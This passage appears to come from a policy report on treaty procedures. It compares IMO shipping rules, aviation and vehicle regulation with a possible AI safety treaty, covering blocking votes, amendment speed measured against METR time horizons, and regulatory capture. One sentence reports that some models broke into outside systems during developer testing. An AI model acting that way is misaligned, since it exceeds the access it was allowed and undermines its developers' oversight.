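| Motion to adjourn | More votes than the other side (57 to 49) | None |
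| Vote on adoption | More than a third of votes cast (36 of 106) | None |
| Objection period, tacit acceptance | Objections from a third of parties (36 of 108), or from parties with half of world tonnage | Counts as acceptance |
| Waiting for approvals, explicit acceptance | 37 of 108 parties that do nothing | Counts against the rule |

The opponents fought so hard in October because of the difference shown in the last column, since the number of states they needed is the same at adoption as in the objection period. A government under pressure from both Washington and Brussels could abstain in London without offending either very much. After adoption, staying silent would have bound it to the framework, and it would have had to send the IMO a formal objection in its own name to avoid that. The 57 states would also have had to hold together for at least ten months, and some of them may have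 wanted only a delay.

A lone objection would also have done little for the United States, because fewer than 200 large ocean-going merchant ships fly its flag. Most of the ships that carry American trade fly the flags of Liberia, Panama and other states, and would have paid the charge even if the United States had objected.

The United States could still have blocked the framework under the tonnage test by pressing a few large registries to object, but this would have been slower and riskier than winning an adjournment by eight votes.

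The adjournment also delayed rules that hardly anyone opposed. The IMO had bundled the framework with three other amendments, including tighter pollution limits for ships in the north-east Atlantic. BIMCO called them "hostage" amendments and expected the committee to take them up separately in the spring. Drafters of an AI annex should keep contested rules and routine updates in separate packages.

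### The majority in 2026

The IMO's members returned to the Net Zero Framework at the end of April 2026. Nearly 100 delegations spoke, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus* (2026). UCL counted 59 states willing to accept the original framework as the basis for further work, according to WorldPorts' *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework*. A rival proposal from Argentina and others, with a fuel standard but no charge or fund, had 24 supporters, and one from Japan had seven. Five governments that had voted to adjourn in October now backed the framework, as did ten that had abstained or taken no position then, while only two moved the other way.

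UCL described this as a pendulum swinging back, which is fair, but support from 59 states was fragile. If the supporters of all three proposals had voted on adoption, 90 states would have taken part and the framework would have needed 60 votes, one more than its supporters could provide. This estimate treats speeches as votes and assumes that no state backed both rival proposals.

The framework survived another round of talks in September largely intact, despite a push against it by the United States and several oil producers, according to Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*. A working group in November ended without an agreed text. Most states that spoke still backed the original design, but the group did not adopt a summary of informal talks led by Japan and Singapore, because some members objected to giving it formal status (Ship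 & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026)). By then, several delegations were arguing that the annex should not include a compulsory contribution of any kind.

The committee was to meet from Monday 30 November to Thursday 3 December, and the adjourned session was to resume on Friday 4 December to vote on adopting the framework. On the opening day, the IMO gave the Friday to the regular committee instead, as Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported. The adjourned session never reconvened, and nobody voted on the framework.

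The committee did agree on an outline for a new package, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) compares with the old one:

- One emissions limit replaces the two, and splits into two later. The outline does not give the date of the split or the level of the limits.
- Companies could meet their targets by investing in projects to cut shipping emissions instead of paying into the fund. Under one version they could earn a return on the investment, so a ship might profit from missing its target. The idea came from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq.
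- The rules would start in 2029 instead of 2027, with ships having to comply from 2030.

Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports that the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote. Dominguez argued that forcing a vote would make it harder to agree the guidelines, checks and fuel certificates that any scheme needs. His argument is partly persuasive, because a rule that passes narrowly still depends on port inspectors in the states that opposed it. But Dominguez also said that talks in April 2027 will start from the new text, not from the framework that 63 states approved.

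Tonga warned that the paper only postpones the main disputes to the next session. According to The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions*, the committee will meet again for one day on 8 April 2027, and the adjourned session could resume on 15 October. That would be two years after the adjournment.

The opponents won concessions without assembling a formal block, because the majority either did not want to adopt a rule against the United States, Saudi Arabia and their allies or could not be sure of a two-thirds vote. Support from the companies concerned did not save the framework. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, said it was disappointed and that investors urgently needed certainty. AI companies' backing may likewise not be enough to carry an international standard past a hostile government.

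The delay also hurts the opponents, because without a global rule, ships still face a patchwork of regional charges. The EU already makes ships pay for emissions on voyages to and from its ports. Governments drafted wording in October 2025 to prevent such a patchwork by making the framework the only global measure of its kind.

### Rejecting the health regulations

The American rejection of the amended International Health Regulations in July 2025 exempted only the United States, so it had a much smaller effect. The amendments created a new level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and called for each state to name an authority to coordinate its duties. The administration took the procedure seriously enough to reject them on 18 July, the day before the deadline. It objected that the wording was vague and might let the WHO influence American health policy, and pointed out that without a rejection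 the amendments would have bound the United States even after it left the organisation.

Italy and Israel also rejected the amendments that month. Austria entered an objection as a precaution because its parliament had not finished approving them, so a count of rejections includes some governments that did not disagree with the text. The same is true of the count for the earlier amendment on deadlines, which Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected.

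Opting out kept the dispute small, but an outbreak in a state that rejected a reporting rule can still spread to states that accepted it.

### Threatening to withdraw recognition

Under mutual recognition, a powerful state can put pressure on another by withdrawing its recognition. On 29 January 2026 President Trump announced on social media that the United States was withdrawing approval from Bombardier's Global Express business jets and all other aircraft built in Canada until Canada approved several Gulfstream jets made in Georgia. He also threatened a 50 per cent tariff. Canada's regulator had been slow to validate the American approvals of the Gulfstream jets, reportedly because of questions about ice in the fuel system.

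American airlines fly hundreds of Canadian-built regional jets, so carrying out the threat would have grounded much of their network. A White House official soon said that the threat did not cover aircraft already in service, and the FAA issued no grounding order in the following days. The FAA's power to withdraw a design approval is meant for safety problems, and nobody had identified a defect in the Canadian aircraft.

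The episode was short, but it exposed a weakness in recognition agreements. Suppose Canada's AI safety institute spent six months reviewing an American model because it doubted the developer's tests, and Washington responded by refusing every Canadian test report. Canada would be penalised for doing the second check that validation is meant to allow. An AI agreement could reduce this risk by copying the vehicle agreement, which lets a country stop sales only if it finds a specific fault in a specific product, and requires it to notify the authority that issued the approval. Withdrawing recognition for political reasons would then at least be a clear breach.

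### Tools against a holdout

Treaties can limit what a state gains by refusing to join. Under MARPOL's equal-treatment rule, for example, a tanker registered in a state outside the air pollution annex still has to burn low-sulphur fuel when it calls at Rotterdam, whether or not its flag state agrees. The rule works well because ships have to enter port to earn money.

States sometimes refuse an international standard because they already have a strict law of their own. When the IMO adopted double-hull requirements for oil tankers in 1992, the United States declared that they would bind it only with its express approval, because Congress had already passed a law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill that was in some respects tougher. A state with strict AI rules might hold out for the same reason, and an equal-treatment clause would do no harm then.

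The FAA has rated foreign aviation authorities since 1992. Airlines from a country with the lower rating cannot add routes to the United States or have American partners sell seats on their flights. Mexico lost its top rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023, after changing its aviation law. India took a little over a year to recover its rating, and Thailand took more than nine years.

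The EU's air safety list, published since 2006, can cover every airline that a country's authority supervises. Indonesia's airlines were all on it in 2007, and the last of them came off in 2018.

Both lists have worked mainly on countries that need access more than the listing country needs their airlines. In April 2022 the EU added some twenty Russian airlines to its list because Russia was letting them fly foreign-owned aircraft without valid airworthiness certificates. Russia continued to allow this. Its airlines had already lost access to EU airspace because of the invasion of Ukraine, so the listing took little away from them.

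Trade conditions once helped bring in the United States. Under the Kigali Amendment on refrigerants, parties must stop trading the controlled chemicals with non-parties from 2033. American manufacturers wanted to keep their export markets and lobbied for ratification, which the Senate approved 69 to 27 in September 2022. The shipping framework had no comparable support from American industry because the United States has few ships.

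### Blocking an AI rule among sixty parties

If an AI safety treaty had 60 parties, the number the United Nations lists for the vehicle agreement, the SOLAS thresholds and those for a new vehicle regulation would give the following results.

| | SOLAS thresholds | Vehicle thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| "No" votes that defeat a rule if all 60 vote | 21 | 13 |
| "No" votes that defeat a rule at minimum attendance | 7 of 20 | 7 of 30 |
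| Objections that block it after adoption | 21, or parties with half of world tonnage | 13 |

According to the draft revision circulated by the European Commission (2015), the vehicle agreement fixes the number of parties when the UN notifies them of a regulation, so supporters cannot dilute the objections by recruiting new members afterward.

The United States could not block anything alone under either treaty if only the number of states counted. The EU could block a measure under both if all 27 members joined and acted together. States with nothing at stake would also count. Thailand, Türkiye and Viet Nam declared when they joined the vehicle agreement that they would apply none of its regulations, yet any party can help block a new one. Most parties to an AI treaty would have no frontier developer, and a powerful state could pressure them much as Washington did before the shipping vote.

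SOLAS also has a tonnage test, and the natural substitute for tonnage is computing capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the AI supercomputer performance in its dataset and China 15 per cent. The survey dates from early 2025 and covers only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers, so the exact shares are uncertain.

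The conclusion does not depend on exact shares, though. On those figures the United States has 75% of capacity, so it could block any rule alone, while all the other states together could not. To bring the American share down to half, the others would have to triple their capacity while the United States added nothing. For an undercount of China's machines alone to bring it down that far, China would need to have more than four times the capacity the survey found. No shipping registry has as much as a fifth of the tonnage, so the same clause that spreads power among several flag states would give one state a veto over AI rules.

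The result also depends on how drafters assign data centres to states. SOLAS counts ships by flag, and the equivalent would be to count data centres by location. A data centre that an American company built in the Gulf would then add to the host state's share. Counting by ownership would raise the American share further.

Drafters could weaken the veto by setting the threshold at 80 per cent. The United States would then need a partner to block a rule, and China would be enough. Drafters could also copy the EU's Council of ministers, where a blocking minority must include at least four states, but this would hardly constrain the United States, which found far more than three partners in the shipping dispute. If they dropped the capacity test instead, the United States would object alone, and the rule would enter into force for 59 parties that together had a quarter of the world's capacity.

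That last outcome is better than it sounds if the 59 can apply the rule to American models in their own markets. A capacity veto leaves them without a common rule to apply, so an AI treaty should probably not include one, even though Washington might then be less willing to join.

### Leverage over the supplier

For AI, the equivalent of a port is the market in which a company sells access to its model. A treaty could require each party to treat models from outside states no more favourably than domestic ones, so that an American developer would have to pass the same tests as a French one before selling in France. The duty would fall on the company, so the American government's objection would not excuse it. The EU's AI Act already applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based.

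Countries that buy a product have occasionally overruled the state that supplies it. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the EU did so the next day, while the FAA still considered it safe to fly. The United States grounded it on 13 March. European regulators then insisted on their own review before letting it fly again. Boeing needed more than FAA approval to sell the aircraft worldwide, and the American government could do little about it.

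Conditions were unusually good for grounding the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Two crashes had killed 346 people, many governments acted within days of each other, and airlines had other aircraft to fly. A government that turned away an American AI model because of a worrying test result would have less evidence to show its public, and its decision would cause more disruption. A port that refuses one ship can unload the next, but a country whose hospitals, banks and software firms run on one company's model cannot replace it overnight. The substitutes might be Chinese models, which some governments would trust less.

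Enforcing a standard against a powerful holdout would also risk retaliation. In the shipping dispute, Washington threatened to restrict port access and visas and to impose tariffs over a charge on fuel. It could also threaten the supply of AI models and chips, and a state that depended on both would hesitate to enforce a rule against an American developer.

The strongest source of counter-pressure is further up the supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and much of the rest of the work happens in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. The Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and Japanese governments could jointly make supply conditional on safety rules, but they rely on the United States for their defence, so they would be unlikely to do it except in an emergency.

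California requires large developers to explain how they take account of international standards, and this duty applies whether or not the United States joins a treaty. A good international standard could therefore influence the companies that matter most even if the federal government refused to sign it, unless Congress overrode state law.

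## Speed: can the rules keep up?

The shipping climate framework stalled because powerful governments opposed it. Most technical rules don't face such opposition, and for them the main attraction of tacit acceptance is speed. Its reputation for speed comes largely from SOLAS, because governments tried both explicit and tacit acceptance on that treaty.

### The old SOLAS and the new

Governments adopted the 1960 version of SOLAS on 17 June 1960, and it entered into force on 26 May 1965. They meant to keep it current with periodic amendments, but each amendment needed formal acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. None of the six sets adopted between 1966 and 1973 ever took effect. The procedure proved too slow to bring amendments into force within a reasonable time, according to the UN Atlas of the Oceans' *SOLAS Convention*.

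The 1966 amendments dealt with fire safety on passenger ships, a year after a fire on the cruise ship *Yarmouth Castle* killed 90 people. The US Congress passed a law in 1966 requiring passenger ships using American ports to meet the new fire rules. Elsewhere, the rules had to wait until governments put the stalled amendments into the 1974 version of SOLAS. That treaty entered into force on 25 May 1980, making the fire rules binding treaty law more than 13 years after the vote.

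The first amendments to the 1974 SOLAS convention were adopted in November 1981 and entered into force by tacit acceptance on 1 September 1984. Those 33 months are slow by today's standards, but shipowners knew the date well in advance.

The treaty on load lines, the marks that show how deeply a ship may be loaded, suggests that governments had not simply become more diligent by the 1980s. It belongs to the same organisation but kept the old procedure. i-law's *1971 Amendments to the International Convention on Load Lines, 1966* still lists changes adopted in October 1971 as not in force, 55 years later. Governments added tacit acceptance to the treaty through a 1988 protocol, but the protocol needed ratification, which took until February 2000.

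### Where the time goes

A rule passes through four stages: experts draft it, governments vote on it, states have a period in which to object, and each state then puts the rule into its own law and applies it. Tacit acceptance changed only the third stage, which used to be an open-ended wait for ratifications.

| | Drafting | From vote to entry into force | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAS | Often several years | 19 to 43 months for changes adopted between 2016 and 2018 | Rules on a ship's structure mostly reach the fleet as owners replace ships, over 25 years or so |
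| MARPOL | Often several years | At least 16 months, including at least ten for objections | Many fuel rules also cover existing ships, from a date in the text |
| ICAO standards | About two years from proposal to adoption | About eight months until states must apply them, including about three for disapproval | Each state changes its own rules or files a difference |
| UN vehicle regulations | Two years of intensive work for automated driving, after a decade of preparation | About seven months, including six for objections | Authorities can start approving products at once, but making the equipment compulsory takes national law |

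The long waits for SOLAS changes are partly deliberate. The IMO's safety committee tries to bring most of them into force together every four years, so that shipyards do not have to keep altering their designs. The UK government's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2020) gives 1 January 2020 as the entry date for changes adopted in May 2016 and June 2017, and i-law lists the same date for others adopted in November 2016 and May 2018. The May 2016 changes waited more than three and a half years, although the treaty would have allowed them to take effect after 18 months. The committee can depart from the cycle, as it did for lost containers.

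MARPOL's drafters often write future steps into the rule. In 2008 governments agreed to cut the sulphur allowed in ships' fuel from 4.5 per cent to 3.5 per cent in 2012 and 0.5 per cent in 2020, with a review that could have put off the last step to 2025. They needed no new amendment to tighten the limit. The disadvantage is that fixed dates can become outdated if adoption is delayed. BIMCO points out that the dates in the Net-Zero Framework would already need changing after a one-year delay.

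Vehicle regulations move fastest after the vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *Status and entry-into-force of UN Regulation proposals* (2026) expects amendments adopted in March 2026 to enter into force on 2 October. A regulation on emergency lane keeping, which governments adopted in June 2025, was in force on 11 January 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. But governments must also prepare before they vote. EU member states, for example, must agree a common position through a formal decision before each session of the vehicle forum, according to the Council of the EU.

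### Lane keeping, from 60 to 130 kilometres an hour

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, was the first binding international rule for cars that drive themselves while the driver attends to something else. Governments adopted it in June 2020, and it entered into force in January 2021. It allowed the systems only on roads with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists, and only up to 60 kilometres an hour, which in practice meant motorway traffic jams.

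In June 2022, two years after the first vote, governments raised the limit to 130 kilometres an hour and allowed automatic lane changes. These changes entered into force in January 2023. So it took about 31 months from the first vote to reach a usable motorway speed, including six months for the objection period on the second version. Most of the rest went on collecting experience and agreeing the new text, which is hard to criticise because governments had to judge whether a car could brake safely at twice the speed.

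Companies then needed time as well. Mercedes-Benz already had approval for a system that runs at up to 60 kilometres an hour, but it did not get German approval for a 95-kilometre-an-hour version until December 2024, almost two years after the UN regulation began to allow higher speeds.

### Ten years on automated driving

The newer rules cover vehicles that need no driver at all. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) puts the time needed to finalise the draft at roughly ten years. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) separates this into a decade of groundwork and two years of intensive drafting. The later steps went quickly:

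- **January 2026:** the expert group adopted the draft.
- **March:** parts of the text were still in square brackets, the usual sign that governments have not settled the wording, according to the record on GlobalAutoRegs.
- **24 June:** the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body for vehicle rules, voted in favour.
- **30 July:** the UN sent the new regulation to the parties to the 1958 agreement, which gave them six months to object.
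- **30 January 2027:** the regulation enters into force unless more than one-fifth of the parties have objected.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives the expected entry into force as about a month after the vote, which conflicts with the six-month period set in the formal notice from the United Nations (2026).

The objection period is a sixth of the roughly three years the regulation will have taken since intensive drafting began, and about a twentieth of the total if the groundwork is included. The American company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, so the international rule will arrive more than six years after the product. Cities and national governments have had to manage without it in the meantime.

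The forum adopted the rules in two forms. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records a regulation under the 1958 agreement, which provides for mutual recognition, and a global technical regulation under the 1998 agreement, whose parties include the United States and China. Governments that voted for the global technical regulation still have to take it through their own rule-making, which took about three years for door locks. Some may be quicker this time. Before the forum had voted, one delegate described a national regulation based on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

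The forum also adopted 92 amendments to existing vehicle regulations. Many of those regulations assumed that a car has a driver and driver controls. An AI treaty would have the same problem if its rules assumed, for example, that a person reads a model's answer before anything acts on it.

The content of the automated-driving rules may matter more for AI than the timetable. Regulation 157 contained a speed limit, which governments had to amend. The new rules require a manufacturer to present a safety case rather than meet a single pass mark. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system, show that its simulations are credible, and keep monitoring and reporting performance after the sale. The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. The regulation can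 therefore stay the same while the software changes, but it leaves a great deal to whoever judges the safety case. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called them the beginning of an evolving framework.

### Faster tracks

Aviation regulators can change airlines' obligations within a day. When a regulator finds a dangerous defect in a type of aircraft, it issues an airworthiness directive, an order to inspect, repair or stop flying the aircraft. Under ICAO's annex on airworthiness, a country that receives a directive from the country where the aircraft was designed must either adopt it or assess it and take appropriate action. That duty hardly ever changes, even though regulators issue new directives all the time.

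In October 2025 an Airbus A320 operated by the American airline JetBlue pitched down without warning. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one of the flight-control computers. On 28 November the EU's aviation safety agency issued an emergency directive affecting around 6,000 aircraft, most of which had to go back to an earlier version of the software. By 1 December Airbus reported that fewer than 100 were still waiting for the fix.

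An AI agreement could copy this. The authority in a developer's home country would issue a warning, and other authorities would have to act on it within days, perhaps by ordering cloud providers to go back to the previous model. This system would work badly for models with published weights, because no one has a list of who is running them, whereas Airbus knows where its aircraft are.

Fast rules can also be wrong. Nine days after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. A second 737 MAX crashed four months later.

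Shipping's emergency procedure is much slower. In 1994 the parties to SOLAS agreed that, in exceptional circumstances, a conference of the parties could shorten the objection period from a year to six months. That September the ferry *Estonia* sank in the Baltic, killing 852 people. The disaster led governments to adopt new stability rules for such ferries in November 1995, but shipowners still had to rebuild ships, and the rules did not enter into force until July 1997, 19 months after the vote and almost three years after the sinking.

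The most useful precedent is probably ICAO's ban on lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft. ICAO's Council adopted the ban on 22 February 2016, and it took effect 39 days later, on 1 April. The Council could act this quickly because the annex on dangerous goods obliges states to comply with a separate document, the Technical Instructions, which ICAO can change without amending the annex. States had agreed to the annex through the ordinary procedure and had accepted that the details would change.

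Delegation of this kind does not guarantee speed. After the Novichok poisoning in Salisbury in March 2018, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention used its simplified procedure to add that family of nerve agents to the list of controlled chemicals. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. The speed of adjustments under the Montreal Protocol is also limited by how quickly the parties can negotiate them.

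### Objection periods measured in AI progress

In 2025 METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon, now a widely used measure of AI progress. METR times human experts on a set of software tasks, then runs AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty rather than the model's speed, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

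METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates that the time horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. Counting only models since 2024, it doubled every 89 days. The growth factor over an objection period is two raised to the number of doublings, which is the period's length divided by the doubling time.

| Objection period | Doublings at 131 days | Growth in horizon | Doublings at 89 days | Growth in horizon |
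|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO standard, 3 months | 0.7 | 1.6 times | 1.0 | 2 times |
| UN vehicle regulation, 6 months | 1.4 | 2.6 times | 2.1 | 4 times |
| MARPOL minimum, 10 months | 2.3 | 5 times | 3.4 | 11 times |
| SOLAS rule on lost containers, 13 months | 3.0 | 8 times | 4.4 | 22 times |
| SOLAS default, 2 years | 5.6 | 48 times | 8.2 | 290 times |

METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes, or just over five hours. If a treaty body had voted on a rule that month with a 13-month objection period, and the slower trend had continued, the best models' horizon would have reached about 43 hours, roughly a working week, by the end of the period. At the faster rate, the horizon would double about once even during the 90-day window in MIRI's draft treaty.

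But the objection period accounts for the smaller part of the delay. The automated-driving regulation took three years from the start of intensive drafting to entry into force, long enough for more than eight doublings at the slower rate. Without the objection period, there would still be time for seven.

Two studies give reasons not to take these numbers too literally. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between two and thirty minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a doubling does not always represent the same amount of progress. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty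 in the human completion times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times, however, could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The calculation above depends mostly on the doubling time, which is more reliable than the horizons.

A more basic objection is that benchmarks overstate what models can do in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict. Real work is messier than a test, so the gap is plausible. But even if capability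 in real work doubled only once a year, it would still grow eightfold during a three-year process, so the gap would change the argument less than one might expect.

Other measures point to fast progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Three months later, about as long as ICAO's disapproval period, its estimate was 4.7 months. Two newer models have since done much better than that trend.

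### What would last and what would date

Some rules last even when the technology they govern changes quickly. Under the Chicago Convention, every aircraft flying internationally has needed a certificate of airworthiness since the 1940s, when most airliners had propellers. ICAO has amended the requirements for the certificate many times, but the duty to have one remains. AI rules likewise differ in how quickly they become outdated.

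| Rule | What could make it out of date | Where drafters could put it |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for named dangers and give the authorities the results | A new danger, or harm before the stage at which testing is due | Treaty articles, with the list of dangers in an annex |
| Report serious incidents within 72 hours | New kinds of incident | An annex, changed by tacit acceptance |
| Let inspectors see models, records and staff | Very little | Treaty articles |
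| Apply the rules above a certain amount of training computation | Cheaper training, or new ways of improving models | A value that a technical body can change, with a review at least once a year |
| Reach a given score on a named test | Models that outgrow the test or have seen its answers | A technical document that can change within weeks |

Even the durable duties need careful wording. Some models have already broken into outside systems while their developers were testing them, so a duty to test "before release" may not be enough. It would be safer to tie the duty to a stage of development that a treaty body can redefine than to the day of sale. Broad duties are also hard to enforce. If developers need only test "adequately", each can decide what is adequate, and a regulator without its own testers can hardly disagree.

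Computing thresholds become outdated as training gets cheaper, and also as developers find improvements that the thresholds were never meant to count. Epoch AI dates the faster progress to April 2024 and links it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. A drafter who set a threshold in 2023 with ordinary training in mind could easily have left out some of the computation these methods use.

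EU lawmakers anticipated the problem. Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the threshold of 10²⁵ operations itself, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which either can extend by another three. This is another form of silent consent, with a timetable close to ICAO's. A treaty could also define its threshold relative to the field, for example as a tenth of the largest training run known to the authorities. Such a threshold would need no amendment as runs grew, but it would miss smaller runs if developers learned to achieve more with them.

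Tests named in a standard go out of date fastest. METR published its current set of 228 tasks on 29 January 2026. The set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or longer, up from 14. On 8 May, 99 days later, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. If ICAO had adopted METR's tasks as a standard on the day they came out and followed its usual timetable, states would have had to start applying them at the end of September, more than four months after METR's notice.

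## Capture: who writes the rules and who checks?

A technical body that can replace an outdated AI test within weeks works with few people watching, and some of them will come from the companies that have to pass the test. Speed therefore makes regulatory capture easier, meaning the bending of rules or their enforcement to serve those who are regulated. Companies can shape a rule while experts are drafting it, gain influence over the authority that approves their products, or, if several states can issue the same approval, apply to the most lenient one.

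Tacit acceptance makes influence over drafting more valuable, because few texts fail once a committee has adopted them. Mutual recognition also rewards influence over an approving authority, because approval from one friendly authority opens every member's market.

### Company staff in government delegations

The best-known accusation of captured drafting is *Corporate Capture of the IMO* (2017), by InfluenceMap, a British think tank that tracks corporate lobbying on climate. InfluenceMap found that business interests had seats in the delegations of 31 per cent of the countries at a recent meeting of the IMO's environment committee. It also accused three shipowners' associations, including BIMCO, of lobbying to delay climate rules until 2023 and keep them voluntary after that.

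The following April, Transparency International's *Weak governance at UN shipping agency delaying action on climate change* added that company employees had dominated some delegations, could determine their government's position, and were not bound by conflict-of-interest rules. Transparency International's *Obstacles to reform at UN shipping agency threaten climate goals* (2018) reported that members of the public often could not find out what their own country's delegation had argued for.

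Psaraftis and Kontovas, two academics with long experience of the committee, examined its attendance lists in *Influence and transparency at the IMO*. At the April 2018 meeting that adopted the first climate strategy, five of Brazil's delegates worked for the mining company Vale, and four of Denmark's 24 worked for the shipping line Maersk. Shipowners' associations sent another 47 people. DNV GL, a classification society (a private firm that inspects and certifies ships), had ten people there, spread across the German and Norwegian delegations and its own trade body.

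Campaigners used the same loopholes. A coalition of environmental groups brought 29 people, including InfluenceMap staff and five people from University College London (UCL). UCL researchers later counted governments' positions on the shipping climate framework. Other UCL staff have attended under a professional association that did not list their university.

Psaraftis and Kontovas concluded that the rules on representation were far too lax, but found no evidence that the shipping industry had coordinated to slow climate action. They criticised InfluenceMap's scoring because it marked down anyone who doubted a measure, even on technical or safety grounds. They attributed most of the delay to a dispute between governments over whether developing countries should have lighter duties. They called these findings conjectures, and intent is very hard to prove either way. Later events fit their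 account fairly well, since by 2025 the main shipowners' association wanted the binding framework and governments stopped it.

Kitack Lim, then the IMO's secretary-general, replied that countries choose their own delegations and may include technical experts from industry, according to Marine Link's *IMO Contests ‘Corporate Capture’ Report* (2017). This is a serious argument, because a transport ministry with three maritime officials cannot judge a new engine design without help, and the people who understand the engine mostly work for companies that make or use it. AI regulators depend on industry even more, because only the developer knows how it trained an unreleased model.

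Expertise and self-interest can also be hard to separate. In 2004 the IMO dropped an earlier decision to require double hulls on bulk carriers after Greece, whose owners control the world's largest fleet, intervened with a study comparing the safety of single and double hulls. An outsider who saw only the result could not tell whether better evidence or industry power had caused the reversal. Banning company experts would therefore throw away useful knowledge. It makes more sense to let them advise but not speak for governments.

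### Boeing's checks on its own aircraft

For more than 50 years, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work while the manufacturers keep paying them. The arrangement was meant to leave well-understood, low-risk items to the company so that government engineers could concentrate on anything new or critical to safety.

The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) records that the FAA delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft. In a company survey that month, 39 per cent of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA reported "undue pressure". Some of the employees in this role knew of safety problems and did not tell the FAA, because no rule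 required them to. On at least two issues, FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour.

The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor on the outside of the fuselage, although the aircraft had two of them. In both crashes, that sensor gave false readings and MCAS kept forcing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

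The committee's investigators, who were Democratic staff, blamed "regulatory capture", but theirs is not the only reasonable account. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and a regulator can be deceived without being captured. Delegation is also normal. *Aircraft Certification*, a comparison by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both rely on manufacturers, in different ways. But the FAA would have been harder to deceive if it had kept the critical tasks for itself. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules, which is a reason to worry about the rules themselves.

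Mutual recognition spread the mistake to other countries. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament in January 2021 that under the EU-US aviation agreement, Europe had become less and less involved in projects the FAA had approved. "We have stopped this trend", he said, according to AIN's *EASA To Strengthen Safety Reviews of U.S.-certified Aircraft* (2021). EASA would do more of its own assessment of safety-critical systems and apply the same policy to Canadian and Brazilian aircraft. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports that EASA had run its own flight tests and simulator sessions before it let the MAX fly again.

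Some of the trust has since returned. In June 2026 the FAA and EASA agreed to streamline approvals for advanced aircraft, with regular reviews by their leaders (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). A month later, after an eight-month safety review, the FAA again let Boeing certify newly built 737 MAX and 787 jets as airworthy (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). This applies to individual aircraft and does not let Boeing approve new designs. Design approval is now slower. Requirements that Congress added after the crashes greatly prolonged the approval of the smallest MAX, which came only in August 2026 (Digital Journal, 2026, *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate*).

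### Choosing a flag

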